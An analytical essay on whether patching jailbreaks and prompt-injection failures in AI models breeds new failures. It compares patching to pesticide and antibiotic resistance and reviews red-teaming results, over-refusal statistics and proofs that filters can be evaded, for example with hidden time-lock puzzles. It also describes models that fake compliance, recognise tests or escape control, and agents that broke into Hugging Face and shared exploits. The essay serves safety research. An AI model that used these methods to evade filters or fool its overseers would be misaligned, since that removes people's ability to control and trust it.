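# Does Patching AI Failures One by One Breed New Ones?

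## The patch cycle and three ways a fix can fail

In a patch cycle, the developer of an AI model looks for failures, fixes the ones it finds and tests the model again. Developers of chatbots and AI agents do this both before and after release. A failure here means that somebody has got the model to do something its developer meant to prevent, and a patch is any change the developer makes to stop it happening again. It is an open question whether repeated patching makes a model steadily safer or eventually stops working, like an insecticide that no longer kills the insects in a field after years of spraying.

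### Attacks, red teams and filters

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the help anyway. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines it as a series of steps. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it, and sends the model the transformed version. The answer is then judged against the *original* request. By that standard, if the attacker wraps a request in a story and the model replies with a story that contains nothing usable, the jailbreak has failed. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

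A prompt injection, as the term is used below, differs from a jailbreak in that the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against the user. For example, if an assistant program sorts someone's email, an attacker could send a message with a line instructing the program to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which leaves them no reliable way to distinguish an order from text they should only read.

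A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system to find its failures before someone else does. The best current red-teaming mixes automated and manual attacks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens a chatbot's incoming requests or outgoing answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can catch what the chatbot itself lets through, but NIST warns that attackers can fool such detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

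### Where a patch can go

A developer who has found a failure can change the model's training, the filter around it, or its instructions. The deepest change is to retrain the model with added examples of the failure paired with the right response, which shifts the model's own behaviour, possibly in ways the developer didn't intend. The developer can instead retrain or adjust the filter, a safeguard classifier, and leave the main model alone. The lightest change is to edit the system prompt, the text the developer places before every conversation, for instance by adding a warning to treat certain kinds of input with care.

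Developers can do some of this work on a schedule. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches every 24 hours after release. Jailbreaks are rare in this example, which makes the patching hard to evaluate, so the developer edits each one it finds into many variants and gives each variant to a different red team member. This precaution is sensible because a patch that stops only the exact wording someone reported fixes very little.

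### One cycle in detail: Phi-3

Phi-3 is a family of small language models that Microsoft released in 2024, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes each stage of the "break-fix" cycle the company used to make the models safer.

The training team started from public collections of safety examples and improved them, in part by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write new answers. It mixed these with ordinary training material and used the mixture for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimization, which pushes the model towards the better of two answers to the same request. The team then ran automated tests on several candidate versions and passed the most promising to Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that worked independently of the training team.

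The red team played two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled adversary" was a typical chatbot user who simply asks for harmful content. The "intermediate adversary" tried to get round refusals with published jailbreaks and other common tricks. Both tried single messages and longer conversations. Much of the testing ran on PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that sends prompts and scores the answers. In some conversations, it used GPT-4 as the attacker. People corrected the scores by hand and carried out the more skilled conversations themselves.

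The training team then built new datasets for specific risks the red team had reported, and used each one for fine-tuning or preference training, whichever worked better. The teams repeated this cycle for "several" rounds, but Microsoft doesn't give an exact number.

After those rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content than before on prompts the red team had used, averaged over the categories of harm. This is a large drop, but the test was about as favorable as one could choose. The red team's findings had shaped the training data, and Microsoft does not report excluding the test prompts, or near copies of them, from that data. The comparison also covers only the start and the end, so it would not show whether a fix in one round caused a new failure that the next round corrected.

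Other tests in the same report had more mixed results. XSTest is a public set of 200 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. Refusing a harmless prompt is called over-refusal. A second test, internal to Microsoft, uses an AI attacker to hold simulated jailbreak conversations with the model and counts those that yield any harm.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreak conversations with some harm |
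|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% | 10.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% | 13.0% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly everything harmful, and more than a quarter of the harmless prompts along with it. Microsoft observed that the two rates often rise together. The Llama 3 row suggests that the price need not be so high. In the jailbreak conversations the Phi-3 models did better than Phi-2, but by a much smaller margin than a 75% drop would lead one to expect. (Phi-2 is a different model, so this is not a true before-and-after comparison.)

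Microsoft's red team later tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model typically refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks. But role-play over several turns got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most evidence on patching comes as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden result. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, gives the usual formula:

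$$ASR = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|}$$

$D$ is the set of test attacks, $Q_i$ is one of them, and $I(Q_i)$ is 1 if that attack succeeds and 0 if it does not. If 30 attacks out of 200 work, the rate is 15%.

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker made and what system was attacked. If each attempt succeeds 4% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has an 87% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87$. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that attacks with reported success rates above 90% against a model on its own were easy for existing safety filters to detect.

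Test results also depend on whether the attacker knows the defence. A fixed list of old attacks shows whether a patch stops known attacks. An adaptive attack, which the attacker builds or adjusts to target a particular defence, can give a very different result. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a test of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but once the attackers adapted, the rate passed 90% for most of the twelve.

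### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint that patching breeds new failures can mean at least three things, which people often confuse. In an invented example, a hardware retailer runs a chatbot that should not explain how to break into a house. A customer discovers that it will if he asks it to play a retired burglar reminiscing about his career. The retailer collects a few hundred such conversations, trains the chatbot to refuse them and releases the new version, but a month later the chatbot is explaining break-ins again.

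Perhaps the burglar trick had always worked in Portuguese too, and all the retailer's training examples were in English. This is a **leftover failure**, one that existed before the patch and that the patch did not cover. The chatbot is no worse than it was, and in English it is better.

Or perhaps a few regular users noticed that the burglar trick had stopped working, spent a weekend trying other approaches, found one that worked and posted it on a forum. This is **attacker adaptation**. The chatbot may have had the second weakness since its first day, so the same hole can also be a leftover failure. But the patch changed what people did, because they had no reason to look for another trick while the old one worked.

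The training itself may also have done damage. Every example paired a fictional frame with a refusal, and the retrained chatbot now treats the absence of fiction as a sign that a request is fine. It answers a blunt question that the old version refused. This is an **induced failure**, meaning one created by the patch. A milder induced failure occurs when a drama teacher asks for a scene with a burglar and the chatbot refuses.

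These failures can be hard to tell apart in practice. The role-play weakness in Phi-3.5-MoE may have been left over from before the safety training, or the training may have caused it. Nobody can tell which without running the same role-play on the model before and after that training.

### Telling them apart

A developer who has kept the old version can easily test for a leftover failure by replaying the new attack on the model as it was before the patch. If the attack works there too, the patch did not create the weakness. Leftovers should be common, since a fix built from examples may reach no further than those examples. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an automated version of the patch cycle, therefore separates resistance to known attacks from resilience to unforeseen ones. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports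 that after a patch had stopped the original exploit, at least one other tested exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals.

A second round of red-teaming shows how often a model still fails after a repair, but not whether those failures existed before it. *ARES* (2026), which describes an automated repair method, reports a failure rate of 63.5% in the first round and 4.3% in the second, after one repair. The remaining failures tended to involve complex reasoning or requests whose harmfulness was open to dispute. *ARES* reports that attempts to remove these failures typically cause a sharp rise in over-refusal. If so, over-refusal is an induced failure, caused by trying to fix the remaining ones.

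Showing that a patch led attackers to adapt requires dated evidence of what attackers did. A successful adaptive attack shows that people *can* get around a fix, but not that the fix prompted them to look for a new method, since they might have found it anyway. Evidence that it did would be new methods appearing faster after a patch than before it, or faster than they appear for a similar unpatched model. The record should also include the effort each attack took, because a patch that turns a ten-minute job into a ten-day one has done some good even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

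The standard for induced failures is stricter. A tester has to give the same inputs to two versions that differ only in the patch, and find a failure in the patched version that is absent from the unpatched one. Models answer with some randomness, so the tester has to repeat each input many times. Any further training can disturb a model, so a careful tester would also train a third copy on neutral material for comparison. Public comparisons between releases rarely come close to this standard. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness both rose and fell between versions, and that the changes varied across categories of harm. Induced failures would produce this pattern, but successive releases differ in much more than one patch.

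### Where the breeding comparison applies

Of the three, only attacker adaptation and induced failures resemble breeding. An incomplete fix is enough to explain a leftover failure, and a long run of leftover failures can occur even in a model that gets safer every month. In attacker adaptation, the patch blocks some methods and leaves others to spread, roughly as a pesticide leaves resistant insects to reproduce. Induced failures resemble breeding less closely, because the patch creates a new failure but nothing has to survive or multiply.

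Resistance evolution is therefore one hypothesis among several. Patching might be gradually eliminating a limited number of old failures, or fixing only a tiny fraction of an enormous number. New failures might be side effects of retraining that would appear even without attackers. Attackers might be improving for reasons unrelated to patches, such as better tools.

Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025), who draw on red-teaming more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft, are more hopeful. They accept that a mitigation may introduce new risks, but they recommend break-fix cycles to make attacks harder. They compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Buffer overflows were a leading security problem in the early 2000s. They still occur, but layers of defence and safer design now contain most of them.

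## How selection breeds resistance, and whether patching does the same

Genes for insecticide resistance arise by mutation and by the reshuffling of genes between generations. The insecticide then makes these genes more common by killing the insects that lack them. *Insecticide/acaricide resistance in fleas and ticks infesting dogs and cats* gives three conditions for resistance to evolve: individuals must differ in their genes, those differences must affect the animal, and the effects must help it survive and pass the genes on.

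Resistance develops faster when the population is large and exposure is repeated. Alkemade, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *Learning from fungicide resistance* (2025) that larger populations tend to hold more genetic variation, and that repeated or heavy use of one group of fungicides gives resistant strains a bigger advantage. In one wheat pathogen, resistance to the main groups of fungicides has consistently appeared first in Europe, where fungicide use is intense.

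Resistance genes may already be present when treatment starts, arise by mutation during it, or arrive with migrants, according to *Evolution of drug‐tolerant nematode populations in response to density reduction*. A gene already present corresponds to a leftover failure. A new mutation corresponds less closely to an induced failure, because the drug usually doesn't cause the mutation.

### From one in a million to half in three generations

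The simplest model follows the odds of resistance, meaning the number of resistant organisms divided by the number of susceptible ones. Each treated generation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two survival rates. In the notation of Madgwick, Tunstall and Kanitz (2024), in *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides*, with $f$ for a type's share of the population and $\omega$ for its survival:

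$$\frac{f_R'}{f_S'} = \frac{f_R}{f_S} \times \frac{\omega_R}{\omega_S}$$

Suppose that one insect in a million is resistant, and that a spray kills 99% of susceptible insects and no resistant ones. Resistant insects are then 100 times as likely to survive (1 / 0.01), so each treatment multiplies the odds that an insect is resistant by 100. The survivors breed and refill the field, which doesn't change those odds if both types breed equally well.

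| Treatment | Share resistant beforehand | Share of all insects killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0001% | 99.0% |
| 2nd | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 3rd | 1% | 98.0% |
| 4th | 50% | 49.5% |
| 5th | 99% | 1.0% |

After three treatments about half the insects are resistant, the usual threshold for calling a population resistant. A farmer watching only the kill rate would have seen almost nothing wrong until the fourth spraying.

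The number of generations needed to reach any given odds is

$$T = \frac{\log(\text{final odds} / \text{starting odds})}{\log(\omega_R / \omega_S)}$$

which here gives 6 / 2 = 3. A spray that killed 90% of susceptible insects would take six generations to reach the same point, and one that killed half of them would take about twenty.

Strong treatment therefore looks like the worse choice, but only because the example starts with a resistant insect already in the field. Madgwick and colleagues also simulated populations that start with none. In their standard case, ten million organisms each have a one in 100 million chance of mutating, so a resistant mutant appears about once in ten generations at first, and many of those mutants die out by chance. A strong pesticide shrinks the population and leaves fewer organisms to mutate. If no mutant turns up early, resistance can then take *longer*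 on average under the stronger treatment, and sometimes the pest dies out first. (Two of the three authors work for Syngenta, a pesticide maker.)

These versions of the model ignore fitness cost. A resistant strain that breeds more slowly than ordinary ones becomes less common whenever treatment stops, though Alkemade and colleagues note that further mutations can offset this disadvantage. With added terms for refuges and for several treatments used at once, the model can also guide farm programmes against resistance.

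### Two populations that might be evolving

In AI, the evolving population could be the attack methods that people use, or the behaviours inside a single model during training.

| Biology | Attack methods in use | Behaviours inside a model under training |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | One jailbreak or injection method | One learned pattern, such as refusing when a request mentions weapons |
| Variation | Methods differ in language, disguise and length | Patterns differ in what sets them off and what they lead to |
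| Inheritance | People copy and adapt a method | The model's weights carry a pattern into the next round |
| Treatment | The patch | Retraining against observed failures |
| Survival | The method still works, so people keep using it | Retraining leaves the pattern's influence intact |
| Population size | Methods in circulation and people trying them | Number of distinct patterns, which nobody can count |
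| Repeated exposure | One patch after another | One round of tests and retraining after another |
| Fitness cost | More effort, or worse answers | Lower scores on ordinary tasks |
| Reproduction | Copying | *No counterpart* |
| Generation | *No counterpart* | One round of training |

Attack methods have no generations. A jailbreak posted on a forum can go from one user to thousands in an afternoon, or sit unread for a year, so the $T$ in the formula has no unit and the model can't predict when a patch will stop working. One could count patches instead, but each patch is a new treatment. A method that gets past the March patch has no particular reason to get past the April one, especially if the developer wrote the April patch to stop it. (Old patches usually stay in force as well, so a survivor has to get past all of them.)

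That makes patching more like bringing out a new drug each time the old one fails, as medicine has done with antibiotics, than like spraying the same insecticide every year. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, recounts that penicillin-resistant infections were killing people in the 1950s, but new antibiotics arrived fast enough to ease the problem and keep doctors optimistic. Discovery slowed in the late 1960s. By then, more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium, no longer responded to penicillin. By this comparison, patching works as long as developers can produce patches faster than attackers produce new methods.

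The fullest account of the population that selection acts on inside a model is *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It describes a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that make certain actions more likely in certain contexts. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever trash is in view. If reaching earns reward during training, the pattern gains influence over the robot's behaviour.

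Developers add more selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. Ideally this favours the motives they intended, but it can favour any motive that leads the model to pass the tests, including a motive to get released. Developers who keep training against something close to their own tests may also end up with a model that behaves well mainly in tests, or one that gets better at recognizing them. The second problem seems to have occurred to some extent with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

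This mapping is imperfect because patterns don't reproduce, and training adjusts the whole network at once, in a direction calculated to raise its score. Another LessWrong essay, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, compares training to selective breeding rather than natural selection for this sort of task. That analogy is also incomplete, because patterns share weights and weakening one can change another. Patching can therefore induce failures in a way that pest control can't, since killing one beetle doesn't alter its neighbour. Selection also acts only on behaviour that appears in training, so a rare failure that never appears there can survive any number of rounds without being "resistant" to anything.

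The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection and deliberation affect its motives. That gap will matter more as AIs reason for longer about what they are doing.

### How attackers differ from insects

Unlike insects, which do not work out how an insecticide kills them, attackers can read a refusal, guess what caused it and write something new. Some automated attackers combine this kind of reasoning with a process more like insect evolution. The one in *DARWIN* (2026) recombines and randomly varies old methods, but it also takes in methods from outside and analyses why attempts failed.

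In simulations by Madgwick and colleagues, a harsh pesticide reduces the supply of new mutants because fewer organisms remain to mutate. Attackers design their methods, so a harsh patch may do the opposite by prompting more of them to look for new ones. Biology has a weaker version of this effect. Alkemade and colleagues cite a fruit-rot fungus in which a fungicide triggered the movement of transposons, stretches of DNA that jump around the genome and cause mutations.

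Attackers also copy successful methods from one another immediately, rather than inheriting them. This makes them very different from insects but much less different from bacteria, which pass resistance genes to one another on plasmids, small rings of DNA that sometimes cross between species. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) compares plasmids with the text, code and files through which AI agents share know-how. Its example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The agents had set up a message board, where they exchanged exploits and stolen credentials. One agent also passed on a mistaken belief about how its task was scored, and later agents accepted it.

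Jailbreaks also differ from resistance genes in how they persist when they stop being useful. A resistance gene that slows breeding tends to become rarer once treatment stops, but a blocked jailbreak can be kept in a text file indefinitely. If later retraining happens to undo the patch, the old jailbreak works again immediately, so developers have good reason to rerun old attacks after every patch.

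AI developers have some advantages over farmers in fighting resistance. A farmer can spray only his own land, and resistant insects may fly in from neighboring farms. The developer of a hosted chatbot can update every copy at once, and can use one reported jailbreak to train against variants that nobody has tried yet. Developers can't update every copy of a model that people have downloaded, such as Phi-3, because the old version stays on those people's machines. Identical copies are also a weakness until the patch arrives, because a jailbreak that works on one copy works on all of them.

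### Warnings drawn from evolution

Most of the biological comparisons in the literature are not about patch cycles themselves. Stewart's study for the research group AI Impacts, for example, is about early warnings, so it offers little evidence on whether patches breed failures. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little of it would breed resistant microbes. Stewart estimates that this was at least 20 years before resistance became an urgent and widespread problem, and asks whether warnings about advanced AI are comparable. He finds that antibiotic resistance was easier to predict than the risks of advanced AI, had more scientific agreement behind it and gave better feedback, since researchers could grow resistant bacteria in a laboratory. He concludes that famous scientists can raise awareness of a distant risk and that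 governments sometimes act on it.

Chassang's antibiotic analogy is closer to the question. Doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria can still favour resistant ones, and he argues that weak safeguards similarly give a misbehaving AI agent practice at getting round them. Laboratories that run agents under poor security would then be harming everyone else. He also suggests an equivalent of the "reserve" antibiotics that doctors hold back for when other drugs fail. Developers could keep some of their strongest models for monitoring and intervention, out of reach of the agents that might adapt to them.

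*Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS* about AI systems that reproduce and vary, gives a broader warning. According to a summary by HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, much as antibiotics and pesticides have selected for resistance. The paper separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what gets copied, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they no longer do. A company's patch cycle is clearly a breeder scenario. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes his published critical commentary on the paper. He and Simon Friederich had earlier argued in *The Selfish Machine* that natural-selection arguments about AI have limits, while accepting that AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

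*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns the escape argument into a formula. In its model, AI systems reproduce by being deployed, and people cut the number of copies of any system they judge to be serving itself. A system can comply, ignore the rules, fake compliance, or copy itself outside human control. Every option except ignoring the rules slows its growth. In one example, complying reduces growth by 10%, faking by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and the judges misclassify 10% of compliant systems and 10% of openly self-serving ones. A compliant system then grows fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. A smaller penalty favors ignoring the rules, and a larger one favors faking, because the judges sometimes penalize compliant systems by mistake but never penalize fakers.

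The upper limit exists only because the judges make mistakes. With the same costs and a 5% error rate, the formula puts the limit above 100%, so no penalty is too harsh. A developer who accepts the model should therefore improve the tests before softening the penalties. However, the model assumes that a faker always fools the judges, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

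Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, reached a similar result by simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: how well it scores on an alignment test and how much good it really does. Models that score well leave more descendants. A deceptive belief is one that scores well and does harm. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a deliberately deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. (Some of that gap may come from the counting, since the 32% also includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other clusters.)

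Eicher then let the testers respond. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, which is the nearest thing here to a patch cycle, did not help on its own and slightly lowered the real value of the models. Improving the testers' ability to tell good beliefs from bad reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Doing both, with mutation supplying new beliefs, reduced it by about 9 points with no significant loss in scores. These numbers come from probability distributions rather than trained models, so they show only that such an outcome is possible. But both models have the same weak spot, which is the accuracy of the test rather than the amount of pressure behind it.

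### Immunity as a model for safety

Other researchers look to biology for a defence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, criticize "reactive patching" and propose "safe-by-coevolution", in which a system keeps learning from attacks as an immune system learns from germs. The proposal has three steps:

1. Start with a system that verifiably stays within a defined safety margin.
2. Upgrade it through simulated attacks, feedback and continual learning, in such a way that the new version is also within the margin.
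3. Repeat the second step for as long as the system keeps developing.

This has the form of a proof by induction. If the first version is safe and every upgrade preserves safety, every later version is safe. Sun and colleagues would pair a fast model that responds in real time with a slower one that checks its reasoning, and would attack both in a "safety wind tunnel", a simulated test environment. If the system encounters a danger its safeguards can't handle, its developers stop it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a version they can verify.

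The authors state two limits of their analogy. Their method improves one lasting system, whereas evolution works by competition in a population. A species can also lose individuals while it adapts, but a single catastrophic failure of an advanced AI might be irreversible.

The second step of the induction is the weak point because it assumes that an upgrade that repairs one failure leaves the rest of the system safe, which is the very question in dispute about patching. A developer who could verify the margin after every change would have little to fear from ordinary patching either. Without that verification, safe-by-coevolution is a patch cycle in which more of the attacks are simulated before release. That is still useful, since it finds some failures before the public does.

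*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) draws lessons from immunology and cybersecurity, though it acknowledges that such analogies have limits. It notes that the body has to restrain immune cells that react too strongly to its own tissue. The equivalent in a chatbot would be over-refusal, or declining harmless requests.

### Explaining attackers without biology

If a homeowner puts a better lock on the front door and a burglar comes in through a window instead, we don't call that evolution. The ordinary security model assumes an intelligent adversary with a goal and limited resources, who uses the easiest method that works. If that method is blocked, he moves to the next easiest. He copies other people's methods to save work, and keeps his old notes in case they become useful again. This model already includes everything that had to be added to the insect comparison to make it fit attackers.

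Chassang says the bacterial comparison is limited because AI agents can plan ahead. As an alternative, he compares them to insurgents, who hide in small groups within a larger population and are easier to find when their neighbours are willing to report them.

The choice between the biological and security models affects what a developer should do. Alkemade and colleagues suggest lower doses or less frequent treatment to slow resistance, because both keep susceptible strains alive, while Fleming and Chassang warn against exposure that is too weak. A developer therefore can't decide from biology alone whether to patch aggressively or gently. Under the security model, a developer should close every known hole unless doing so is too expensive or causes too much over-refusal.

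The security model is simpler and fits attackers better. Selection still explains cases where nobody is trying to get around a safeguard. A user may stumble on a phrasing that works and keep using it without knowing it is a jailbreak. A bad behaviour can also persist during training because the tests never trigger it.

The dated records needed to show attacker adaptation could also help separate the two explanations. If a patch mostly selects among existing methods, the methods that spread afterwards should be ones already in use before it. Their odds should also grow by a steady factor while their advantage stays constant, as in the insect example. If attackers are designing replacements, many of the successful methods should be new.

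## Whether the supply of failures runs out

Patching can eliminate a model's failures only if their number is limited and each repair removes more than it adds. Several theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, some failures always remain, but real models and attackers meet only some of those assumptions.

### Proofs that some failures remain

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved ($P_-$) and one well-behaved ($P_+$):

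$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the bad source's share before anyone has typed anything. A prompt changes the shares, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was likelier to have produced it. Enough text typical of the bad source therefore makes the whole model behave like that source. The proof requires $\alpha$ to be above zero. It also requires the two sources to differ by at least some amount $\beta$ per sentence, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. There is then a prompt that works and whose length in sentences is

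$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is roughly the gap that remains between the model's behaviour and the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Since $\alpha$ appears only inside a logarithm, making the behaviour rarer adds little protection. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30, so the bad source's share is between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimate that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Training that made the behaviour another thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt by at most about a sentence and a half.

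In an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, Llama 2 13B chat began behaving badly after about three sentences. They used a specially trained copy of the model as a stand-in for the bad source, because nobody knows how to extract such a source from a real model. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger after safety training than before. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

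A second proof, in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), concerns filters on a model's answers. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden whenever the user can decode it. Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. For any permitted answer, some code would turn a forbidden text into exactly that answer. The filter cannot check whether the user knows the code, so it must forbid that answer too. The filter must therefore block everything or nothing.

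For computer programs, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls in a permitted class, unless the class includes all behaviours or none. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but checking what an unfamiliar program does is hard in practice too.

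They add that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden. A filter that checks one conversation at a time has nothing to block. However, the user has to know how the pieces fit together. Every forbidden text consists of letters, but a chatbot can safely print the alphabet because anyone who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text.

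A similar objection weakens the proof about codes. A user who writes a code that turns one particular page of instructions into "Good morning" must already have that page, so the answer teaches them nothing. An attacker would have to use a general-purpose code, whose output rarely looks like "Good morning". The strict result also doesn't cover filters that check the request together with the answer, or filters that read the model's internal activity.

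Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, approach filters through cryptography. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would itself need aligning. They also assume the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time:

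$$f(n,r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

The maker of the puzzle has a shortcut because he built $n$ by multiplying two primes. If $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, squaring $r$ ten times modulo $n$ gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide $2^{10}$ by 6 × 10, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find the shortcut.

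In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random-looking word choices of an innocent prompt. A fast filter can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one, but the model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter on answers can fail, even when it is more powerful than the model, if neither can directly test whether an answer does harm.

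These theorems show that *some* models defeat every fast filter. The model in the proof looks for the hidden puzzle because Ball and colleagues designed it to. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, a thief used an apparently theoretical flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to take more than $60 million. They conclude from their results that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorems don't cover patches that retrain the model itself.

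### Perfection and cost

Safes are usually rated by how many minutes a skilled burglar with good tools would need to open them. The proofs show that certain defences can't be perfect, but most don't establish how much work an attacker must do. The assumptions of Wolf and colleagues, for example, can hold both for a model that fails every afternoon and for one that fails once after a year's work by a large team.

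Glukhov and colleagues accept this. They describe computer security as a field that often faces "unsolvable" problems and manages them with tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Wolf and colleagues also note that a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign, so a limit on prompt length could in theory protect it. This protection grows slowly under their formula. Instructions the developer places before the conversation help more, because the required prompt grows in proportion to the length of those instructions.

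The length of a prompt is a poor measure of the effort needed to find it, since a team might spend six months discovering a single sentence. Someone has to measure that effort on real models, for instance in expert hours.

The proofs also have little bearing on whether patches breed failures. They would hold for a model that nobody had ever patched, so they describe existing failures that patches don't remove.

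### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that when one failure is patched, an AI often finds a similar one that the patch doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the list of prohibited drugs, and it starts planning to invent a new one. After further patches, it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily. The programmers block that too, and all seems well until the AI is too capable for them to edit and notices that it could alter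 people's brains directly.

An AI with preferences $U_i$ settles on a plan $X_i$ that its programmers dislike, so they add a penalty $P_i$ to exclude it. The penalty doesn't remove the AI's reason for choosing $X_i$, so when its range of options next expands, it favours a very similar plan that narrowly avoids the penalty.

For new failures to keep appearing after each patch, three conditions have to hold. The AI must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the plans similar to the blocked one, and the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because a programmer can check every square. Chess fails the third because a program can recognize checkmate, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

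Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that nobody sensible would build an AI that maximizes one thing minus a list of exceptions, because the design is "totally doomed" for many reasons. Yudkowsky replied that advanced AIs of other designs would probably end up maximizing something too. They did not resolve the disagreement. A chatbot today does not obviously meet the first condition, but a person attacking it does, so the argument applies to patching even if the model has no goals.

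Yudkowsky's alternative is to allow an AI only approved actions instead of forbidding bad ones one at a time. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a similar approach for chatbots, which would restrict them to a fixed list of pre-approved inputs and outputs. This would prevent surprises but remove most of what makes a chatbot useful.

### Fixing one attack mechanism at a time

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that AI developers are repeating an old habit from computer security, applying a "bandaid" for the particular mechanism of each attack they find and leaving similar attacks open. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) refused a question about breaking into a car in English and in Japanese, but answered when the request involved both languages. Williams-King and colleagues suggest that the safety training may have included examples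 in each language but none that combined them.

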